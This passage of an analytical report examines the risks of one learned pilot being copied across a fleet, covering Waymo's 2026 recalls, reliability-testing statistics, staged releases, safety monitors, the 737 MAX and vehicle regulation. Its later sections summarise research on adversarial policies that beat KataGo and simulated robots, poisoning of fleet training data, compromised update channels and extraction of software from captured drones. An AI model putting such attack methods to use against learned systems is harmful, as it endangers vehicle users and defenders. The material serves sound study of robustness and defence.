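The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

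On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo took corrective action for the May incidents. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the cars may still use ordinary streets.

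Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere else. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). If the cars in Miami run the same software as those in California, the California incidents are evidence about them too, so it made sense to stop them all. A bus company, by contrast, wouldn't normally suspend its drivers in Miami because some of its drivers in California had ignored traffic cones.

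On 19 November, the company filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The one for closed lanes (26E086) had no finished remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other (26E087) followed a collision on 8 May, when police were directing traffic by hand. According to the filing, as relayed in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software apparently stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight.

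Waymo told Engadget that the two recalls were "standard steps" in improving its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). That description is reasonable for the hand-signal problem, which Waymo had already fixed when it filed the recall. It is less convincing for the closed lanes, because Waymo had recalled its cars for much the same behaviour five months earlier.

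### What central updates achieved

The table lists how long Waymo took to finish a software fix for each flaw, counting from the first event in its filing. For closed lanes, the starting date is the beginning of the period that Waymo reported on.

| Flaw | First event | Fix complete | Days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | Most of the violations that NHTSA counted |
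| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Not by the May filing | – | Service paused in two states in May |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | 11 closed-lane incidents by 9 November |
| Hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | – |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Not by late November | – | All freeway service stopped |

Sending out the software was usually a small part of the delay. Most of the time went into noticing the problem, finding its cause, and writing and testing a fix. The school-bus hotfix, released in stages, reached every car in 12 days, and the work-zone update took 13. The exception was the hand-signal update, which Waymo began sending out in mid-September and took about seven weeks to finish.

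Limits on where the cars may go have worked faster than software fixes. Waymo can impose a limit by changing a map or an operating rule, without retraining anything, and the limit can hardly make the driving worse. A software fix alters how the car behaves in many situations at once, so a change in one place can cause a mistake in another, as the school-bus flaw shows. But when a limit applies to the whole fleet, passengers can lose service because of a problem elsewhere. Passengers in Phoenix and Miami lost freeway rides until Waymo could solve a problem that had most recently appeared in California.

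A limit also works only if the company can describe the danger in advance. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because the map shows where they are, but a ban on flooded streets is harder because nobody knows exactly which streets will flood. The pauses in Georgia and Texas suggest that Waymo's first limit on flooded streets was too loose.

### Many incidents and few injuries

Very few people seem to have been hurt. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and accounts of the San Francisco power cut describe blocked roads, not casualties. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus flaw or the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Of the five recalls, only the one for hand signals followed a collision with another vehicle.

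In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. It is the best-known injury of the period, but no one has shown that these flaws contributed to it. Her injuries were minor, and Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Both federal agencies are investigating. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymos in that city tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the crash rate per million miles fell, which fits the low injury rates described earlier.

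This record doesn't show that the flaws were harmless. Suppose a car that enters a closed freeway lane has a one-in-five chance of hitting a worker or a vehicle. Eleven entries would still all end without a collision about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). If several cars entered the same closure on the same night, the evidence is even weaker, because they may all have avoided a collision for the same reason, such as a crew working at the far end of the site.

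In Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. This counts as one violation with no injuries, the same as if the street had been empty. If stalled cars delayed an ambulance and the patient died, crash statistics probably wouldn't include the death.

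## How can a pilot be tested before every vehicle gets it?

Companies can test a new pilot by running it for a long time and counting its failures. This works well for common failures but takes too long for rare ones, so companies also replay old trips, use simulators and try each release in a few vehicles first.

### The rule of three

If a pilot fails at random λ times an hour on average, its chance of getting through T hours without a failure is

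e^(−λT)

Testers usually want 95% confidence. This means that a pilot only just bad enough to break the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The expression falls to 0.05 when λT is about 3, so the test needs

T ≈ 3 / λ

To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one per million hours, a pilot has to run for about three million hours without one. This follows from the statistical rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 300 days to log those hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 474 days.

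Good pilots often fail this test. A pilot that fails once in two million hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure. A pilot with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would still fail the test about one time in four.

Copying the pilot across a fleet makes it easier to test, because every hour that any aircraft in the fleet flies is evidence about the same pilot. This benefit lasts only while all the aircraft run the same version.

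*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars, and at the US rate about 96 people would die over that distance.

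Testing for less serious events takes much less driving. At 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a few million miles without a crash or an injury would be enough to test for either. But Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the report, pointed out that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. For example, a million miles in sunny Phoenix are poor evidence of how well a car drives in snow.

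Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars covered about 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they could drive 275 million in about 16 months. But if Waymo kept one version on the road that long, it would have to leave known flaws unfixed.

Aviation can set a much harder target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testing 10,000 copies around the clock would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

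A drone that flies over empty land may need far less testing. If an air force will accept one loss per 10,000 flying hours, it needs 30,000 hours without a loss, which a hundred drones flying ten hours a day could provide in a month. That would be good evidence about losses in those conditions, but not about what happens when the same software flies over a city.

### When an old version's record still counts

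At Waymo's pace, a company that released a new version every two months would drive about 34 million miles with each one. If there were no deaths in those miles, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that the version's death rate was below about 8.9 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To make a stronger claim, it would have to count some of the miles that earlier versions drove.

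The safest assumption is that a retrained pilot is a new pilot. Under a UN paper on AI in vehicles, as summarized by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before sending it out. Old evidence can still help with the new assessment, but the manufacturer has to explain why it applies.

This is easiest when the change is small and easy to trace. If engineers alter one line of an ordinary program, they can often work out which functions use it and leave the rest of the test record in place. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so engineers have to compare what the two versions do instead. They can replay recorded trips through both and collect every situation in which the versions choose different actions. An upper limit on the new version's failure rate is then roughly

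λ_new ≤ λ_old + d × q

Here d is the number of differing decisions per hour, and q is the chance that a differing decision by the new version leads to a failure.

Suppose the old version has driven three million hours without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below one per million hours. The new version makes a different decision once every 100 hours. At most one in 10,000 of these decisions can lead to a failure if they are to add no more than one failure per million hours. By the rule of three, engineers have to check 30,000 differing decisions and find no failures. The three million recorded hours contain about that many, so computers can check them without any more driving.

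A recording shows only what happened after the old version's choice. If the new version pulls out where the old one waited, engineers need a simulator to estimate how the other cars would have reacted. Any error in the simulator then becomes an error in the test, which is a serious weakness. The drone-racing network that scored best in simulation on the smaller drone was the worst of the five that flew on the real one.

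Another shortcut is to estimate the latest version's reliability from the improvement after each past repair, but this still takes too much testing, because common bugs show up early and the remaining ones take longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

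### Better on average, worse in some cases

The trend also assumes that each version is at least as good as the last, and retrained pilots often break that assumption. For example, an old version handles 9,500 of 10,000 recorded situations correctly, and a new one handles 9,700. The new version seems to have fixed 200 mistakes. But it may have fixed 400 and introduced 200 others, because

new errors = old errors − fixed + broken

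and 500 − 400 + 200 is also 300. The total score is the same whether the new version broke 200 cases or none.

Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in image recognition. They used the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Their training method gives extra weight to examples that the old model got right, which makes the new model more likely to agree with it on those examples. This reduced negative flips but didn't eliminate them, and it can't protect a skill that the training examples don't include.

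Which cases the new version breaks matters more than how many it breaks. If 40 of them involve stopped school buses, and the test contains only 50 such scenes, the new version is dangerous around school buses, yet those 40 errors lower its total score by only 0.4 percentage points. Waymo's August 2025 release had a regression of this kind, and its cars began driving past stopped school buses.

Engineers can score the pilot separately in each kind of situation and refuse to release a version that gets worse in any of them. But with 1,000 kinds of situation and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, even a harmless update would raise about ten false alarms. Someone has to investigate each one, and a team that has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real problem.

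A short test reveals a regression as large as the 15-point fall in the phone-packing experiment, but a regression that affects one situation in 10,000 may first appear on the road.

### A staged release

In a staged release, a company sends the new version to a few vehicles and waits before sending it to the rest. Suppose the version has a fault that appears once in 10,000 vehicle-hours. A trial of 50 vehicles for 100 hours gives 5,000 vehicle-hours, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

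1 − e^(−5,000/10,000) ≈ 39%

The company is therefore more likely than not to miss the fault. If it then sends the version to 4,000 vehicles, the fault will appear somewhere in the fleet about every 2.5 hours.

The trial needs 30,000 vehicle-hours for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. That means running the 50 vehicles nonstop for 25 days, or 300 vehicles for 100 hours. Alternatively, if the first 50 vehicles show nothing, the company can add an intermediate stage of 400 vehicles for another 100 hours, which has about a 98% chance of showing the fault.

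| Vehicles with the new version | Chance of seeing the fault in 100 hours | Further faults during a 24-hour reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.12 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | almost 100% | 9.6 |

The last column assumes that the company needs a day after the first fault to recognize the problem and withdraw the version. A staged release limits the harm during that day even when the early stages are too small to reveal many faults.

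The table's figures also depend on someone recognizing the fault when it appears. If the old version already braked hard for no reason once every 2,000 hours, the company would expect 2.5 such events in a 5,000-hour trial. If a new fault that looks the same raised the expected number to 3, nobody could tell the difference. A collision is easier to notice than a slight increase in harsh braking, so the trial is least useful for faults that resemble ordinary bad driving.

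In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Grazebrook (2016) asked why companies should run test fleets at all. He argued that realistic road tests put the public at just as much risk as a carefully monitored gradual release, and that every car should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. He is right that a release to customers can produce far more evidence. But the risks aren't equal if the test cars have trained drivers ready to take over, and Kalra and Paddock say they almost always did at the time.

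### Events that a small trial won't meet

Adding vehicles to a trial helps to find a fault whose triggers are scattered around the streets, but not one triggered by something that affects the whole city at once. If a citywide power cut happens on average once in 1,000 days, a 100-hour trial has about a 0.4% chance of including one, whether it uses 50 vehicles or 4,000. For a 95% chance, the trial would have to last about 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Spreading it over ten cities with separate power grids would cut this to about 300 days.

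A trial of 50 cars could be misleading even if a power cut happened during it. The trial would correctly show what each car does, but not the queue for remote help that forms when 4,000 cars do the same.

Companies therefore have to create common triggers themselves. They can switch off the traffic lights on a test track, send the cars false satellite positions or cut their link to the server. They can also have hundreds of parked cars request help at the same moment, which tests the operators without stopping any traffic. These tests are faster than waiting years for real triggers, but they cover only events that someone has thought of.

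### Going back to the previous version

The quickest way to fix a bad release may be a rollback, which returns each vehicle to the previous version. Vehicles can store the old software so that they don't have to download it again. UL, a testing and certification company, notes that it must be possible to restore the previous state after a failed or interrupted update. That requirement doesn't cover a release that installs correctly but makes vehicles drive badly, so someone with the authority to withdraw a release must be available at any hour.

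A rollback brings back the old version's flaws, including any security hole that the new version closed. The old version may also no longer work with the current maps or servers, unless engineers have kept them compatible and tested the combination.

A vehicle usually has to stop before it can safely change its control software, so a rollback can prevent later failures but can't help a drone that is about to hit a hill.

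### A simple monitor over a complex pilot

A safety monitor, a small program separate from the learned controller, can act within that time. It checks each proposed action against a few fixed limits. If an action would take the vehicle beyond them, the monitor rejects it and switches control to a simple backup, which might brake the car or level the aircraft's wings and climb. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over from human pilots in the same way when they are about to fly into the ground.

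The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres

to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 3 metres first. The monitor must therefore start braking when an obstacle is still about 22 metres away, even if the learned controller might have steered round it a moment later. A more cautious limit prevents more collisions, but it also makes the car stop more often for no good reason.

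Monitors can reduce the amount of testing. If the limit is one accident per million hours, testers could first run the controller for 30,000 hours without a dangerous situation, which would show that it creates fewer than one per 10,000 hours. If the monitor then handled all of 300 staged dangerous situations, that would show that it misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying these two limits gives one accident per million hours. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, but the test needs only a hundredth of the driving that a direct test would.

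However, the 300 situations must resemble the dangers that the controller will actually create. If a dirty camera hides a cyclist from both the controller and the monitor, a test with clean cameras will overstate the protection. A monitor with its own sensors is less likely to miss the cyclist when the controller does. Butler and Finelli object more broadly to claims of very high reliability that depend on two programs failing independently. They argue that no feasible experiment can establish that independence.

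Monitors also work only for dangers that a simple rule can describe. A monitor can easily check that an aircraft stays above 300 metres, but telling whether an officer wants a car to wait depends on judgments that the learned pilot exists to make. The monitor is also shared across the fleet. If the monitor responds to danger by stopping the vehicle in the road, an event that triggers every monitor in a city will cause the same traffic jam as a flaw in the pilot.

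### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes showed how badly a small protective program can go wrong when every copy of an aircraft has it. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled, so it added software called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

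On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, false sensor readings caused MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS was hand-written software that did what its designers had specified. Such a fault would be harder to find by inspection in a learned pilot.

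Once an aviation authority approves a design, the manufacturer can build hundreds of aircraft to it without proving the design again each time. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amended version of the 737, which it first certified in 1967, so some of the older aircraft's evidence carried over. But during development, Boeing had raised the amount by which MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the safety analysis didn't properly reflect the change. Reusing an old version's test record for a new learned pilot carries the same danger if nobody checks where the two behave differently.

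Long flight testing would have been a poor way to find the flaw in MCAS. The MAX fleet had made roughly 500,000 flights by the second crash, or about one crash per 250,000 flights. Showing with 95% confidence that crashes were rarer than that would have taken 750,000 flights without a crash. Reviewers could have found the problem from the design by asking what MCAS would do if its sensor failed.

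Sensors fail on one aircraft at a time, so nothing triggered the flaw across the whole fleet at once. The crashes were therefore more than four months apart, which left time to act. After the first, the FAA told crews how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators grounded the type worldwide only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

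The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. A fleet with one learned pilot would lose the variation between crews that prevented an accident that day.

### What regulators require

Road vehicles now have the most detailed rules. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their virtual tests are credible, monitor vehicles after release and record safety data. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

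The draft rules set no number of test miles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that they depend instead on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, and authorities can demand demonstrations or more tests. This is sensible, given how many miles the rule of three would require, but it makes protection against a whole fleet failing together depend on how hard the assessor presses the manufacturer about that risk.

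The rules come in two forms, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs). Countries that accept the first must still bring it into their own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The second is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice on 30 July gave countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

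In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. China has written its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a driverless car in trouble must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. That order of options is reasonable for one car, but after the Wuhan stoppage it is more useful to ask how often a whole fleet will have to stop in lane.

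Software updates have had their own UN rules since January 2021. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's online copy, counts a change to configuration parameters as an update, which would seem to cover a new set of weights. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. The manufacturer must also be able to identify how an updated system interacts with other systems, a check that might catch a prediction change that spoils the behaviour around buses.

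For each update, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a record of its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether it affects the vehicle's approval, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the regime as audit-based, meaning that inspectors mainly check whether the company has a sound process and don't drive every release themselves. Draft UN guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that an update must not significantly change a certified function without a new certification. How regulators interpret "significantly" matters because a retrained network can behave slightly differently in thousands of situations and very differently in a few.

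Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains that engineers can't reliably apply existing standards to machine learning because those standards rely on tracing each requirement to code, which can't be done with a network's weights. In response, the committee behind the paper drafted ARP6983/ED-324, the standard described in the first section. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the EUROCAE working group's web page gives 31 December 2026.

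The draft standard would not cover a learned pilot for an airliner. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation for comment in November 2025, and the FAA's roadmap favours starting with less critical uses. So for now, a learned pilot is much more likely to reach a fleet of cars or military drones than a fleet of passenger jets.

Military drones that carry weapons come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing before use and lets commanders and operators keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". After changes to the system, testers must run regression tests on the software to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where possible. The directive doesn't set a number of flying hours, but it requires evidence that the weapon will work against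 adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is harder to provide than evidence that a vehicle can handle traffic, because an enemy can look for the cases that the tests left out.

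## Could an enemy who beats one aircraft beat them all?

An enemy who finds a way to beat one copy of a shared pilot can try it against every other copy. The second fight won't be exactly like the first, but the pilot won't have learned from the loss until its makers release a new version.

### Searching for a flaw

An enemy can deliberately trigger a flaw that would otherwise appear only by chance. Suppose a drone's pilot turns the wrong way when an enemy approaches at a particular angle and speed, which happens in one fight in 10,000. Tests that sample ordinary fights would probably miss the flaw. But an enemy who knows about it can use that approach every time, which raises the chance of the mistake from one in 10,000 to nearly one, even though the pilot's software hasn't changed.

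A long test record gives little assurance against an enemy. The rule of three assumes that dangerous situations come up as often in use as in testing, but an enemy decides how often they come up.

An enemy can also choose when to exploit a shared flaw. It may leave the flaw alone for months, so that no unexplained loss reveals it, and then trigger it in every drone during a large attack.

### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

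In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues searched for such flaws in simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained both by self-play, in which policies learn by competing against earlier versions of each other.

Gleave and his colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker only to beat it. The blocker could play the runner any number of times, but it had no access to the runner's weights and could affect what the runner observed only by moving. Training the blocker took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

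The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal one. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win.

To find out why the trick worked, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the new blocker, so the new blocker had been winning through what the runner saw. Without that information, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of its games instead of 47%.

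Training the runners further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the search, they found another blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner up. One of the retrained runners could also no longer get past a normal blocker.

### A weakness in a superhuman player

The simulated robots weren't especially good at their games, so a stronger policy might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones.

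Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and searched for another attack. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

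Training this second attacker took far more computing, 14% of what KataGo's training had used. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play much better than any human. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs, which is an extreme case of the problem with ranking controllers from worst to best.

The same attacker won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. At its win rates against each program, it would beat on average about 9.7 out of ten copies of KataGo, but only 0.6 out of ten copies of Leela Zero. Exact copying therefore gave a large advantage to an attacker that had learned to beat one program.

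It made less difference to a person who understood the trick. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also beat Leela Zero, and others later used the same idea against several more programs. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and apparently nobody had exploited either weakness before, so years of good service are weak evidence that a system has no flaws of a kind nobody has looked for.

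### Defences that lasted until the next attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions like those in the attack. The second was to train a version of KataGo over nine rounds, each time against a new attacker that had found a weakness in it. The third was to build a program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

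The table shows how often attackers won. Each attacker was trained, at least in the last stage of its training, against the defended program or an earlier version of it. Wang and colleagues' results for the undefended program come first.

| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
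| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used rings of stones, with variations a human player would find minor. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they had trained on, but they hadn't learned the general idea, which an amateur can pick up quickly.

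The defences still helped. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The program also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. In each round, finding a new attack took far more computing than learning to resist it, about 18 times as much overall. Once a pilot's makers know what an enemy is doing, they may therefore be able to teach the whole fleet to resist it with fairly little computing, so the danger comes from attacks they haven't seen.

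Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet a strategy it wouldn't use. Developers also use self-play to train AI combat pilots. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) describes simulated fighter pilots, trained partly by self-play, that won 80% of battles with ten aircraft on each side. Their opponents chose among three styles of flying in fixed proportions, so the score is an average against that mixture and doesn't measure how the pilots would do against an opponent trained to beat them.

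Developers can search for a policy's weaknesses before an enemy does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations where a policy fails and doesn't require training an attacker first. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was at least as thorough as the enemy's will be.

### What would be harder in the air

No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on the learned pilot of a real combat aircraft, and such a pilot would be harder to attack. The attackers in the experiments could lose any number of games while they learned, but in a war each failed attempt may mean losing an aircraft and its crew. Wang and colleagues could also run KataGo's network on any position they liked, while an air force keeps its software secret.

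A Go program receives the exact board position, but a drone has to estimate where an enemy is from noisy radar or camera data, so a trick that depends on exact positions may work once and fail the next time. Still, a combat pilot can't ignore its opponent as the blinded runner did. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the simulated pilots take the state of the nearest enemy aircraft as an input, so an enemy can influence them just by how it flies.

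Physical limits also narrow the choice of tricks, since an aircraft that behaves too strangely will crash. In a sumo game, Gleave and colleagues made any robot that fell over lose at once, so their attacker learned to kneel instead of lying on the ground. It won 88% of games against one trained opponent, but only 62% and 45% against two others, less often than a normal player did. Attacks also worked less well on four-legged robots, which received fewer numbers describing their opponent's body. But *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that policies remained vulnerable even when they had few inputs and could observe everything relevant.

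A precisely tuned trick like those in the Go games would probably be hard to use in the air. A broad habit, such as always retreating in the same way, would be easier to exploit because an enemy could notice it after a few encounters. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes a Ukrainian jamming unit that exploited such a habit. Some Russian drones turned back towards the last place they had a stable signal, and the unit used this to keep them circling until they ran out of fuel. The drones were probably following a programmed rule rather than a learned one, but an enemy can exploit either if every drone has it.

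### A captured aircraft

If an enemy can recover the pilot's software from a crashed drone, it can try millions of attacks on the pilot in a simulator, much as the researchers did with KataGo, instead of experimenting in battle.

Both sides in Ukraine study captured equipment. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes an office under the Ukrainian defence ministry where specialists take apart Russian weapons. One of its finds, in 2025, was a jet-powered Geran-3 attack drone that had run out of fuel and landed intact in sand. The work can take months or years, and some components are nearly impossible to understand without information from their manufacturers.

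An air force can encrypt the pilot's software and have a drone erase it after a crash. But these protections have to work almost every time. If 200 drones come down in enemy territory and each has a 1% chance of leaving the software readable, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A captured copy of a shared pilot can reveal how every other copy would react, whereas one captured human pilot out of 200 could reveal their common training and tactics but not how each of the others would react.

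### Corrupted training data

Fleet learning lets an enemy influence the next version of the pilot. The enemy could break into the store of pooled records and alter them. It could also behave misleadingly in front of the fleet for months, so that the pilot learns to expect a response that the enemy then abandons.

A small share of the training data may be enough to change how a learned pilot behaves. KataGo's developer started only 0.08% of practice games from attack positions, and the program became almost immune to the original ring attack while still playing normal games well. But those games were played honestly and had correct results. Someone trying to teach a bad habit would also have to get past the people or programs that label the records and choose which to use.

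The risk is more direct if vehicles send in changes to the weights instead of records. In the averaging formula from Hinton's argument, one vehicle out of 1,000 has a thousandth of the influence, but only if its change is about as large as the others. Without a limit on size, one false change could outweigh all the others combined. A company can set such a limit, and can record the source of each contribution so that it can remove bad ones and retrain. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research on false rewards in systems where many machines train one policy together, but there seems to be no documented case in a fleet of vehicles.

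### A compromised update channel

An enemy who controls the update channel can install a flaw instead of having to find one. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Businesses became infected by installing the updates, and NotPetya spread from their computers to companies around the world. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

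Vehicles can guard against false updates by accepting only files with a valid digital signature, which shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. This doesn't help if the attacker can get the supplier to sign the wrong file. A fleet operator can add protection by requiring signatures from two organisations with separate computers, and by releasing each update in stages, starting with a few vehicles. Harmful code that stays inactive until a certain date could still pass through every stage unnoticed.

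### Installing a defence everywhere

Copying also helps the defender, because a fleet with a shared pilot can learn a defence once and install it in every aircraft. Something similar happened with commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine in 2014. The drones broadcast signals that let police identify and locate them, and Russian forces used a DJI receiver to find both the drones and their operators. Groups of Ukrainian volunteers then changed the drones' software to stop this, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine Is the First “Hacker’s War”*. Because the drones all had the same weakness, the volunteers could use the same repair on all of them.

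The outcome of such a contest depends on time. Starting from the enemy's first success, the fleet is widely exposed for

(detect + fix + test + release) − reuse

where "reuse" is the time the enemy needs to teach the trick to the rest of its forces. If the result is negative, the fleet has closed the gap before most of the enemy can use it.

Suppose a fleet flies 20 missions a day and normally loses an aircraft on 1% of them. A new enemy tactic raises this to 10%, and the enemy needs 10 days to spread it. The fleet takes 5 days to detect the tactic, 10 to write a fix, 20 to test it and 3 to release it, or 38 days in all. The tactic is therefore in wide use for the last 28 days, during which the fleet loses about 50 more aircraft than usual (20 × 0.09 × 28). Cutting the test to 5 days would reduce the extra losses to about 23 aircraft, but a shorter test is more likely to miss a regression.

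Detection may take longer than five days. This fleet normally loses an aircraft about every five days, so its engineers could easily mistake the first few extra losses for bad luck. An enemy who developed the tactic on a captured copy could also train all its units in secret, which would reduce the reuse time to zero. The fleet would then be exposed for up to 38 days and lose about 68 extra aircraft, though the sudden rise in losses should make the problem obvious sooner.

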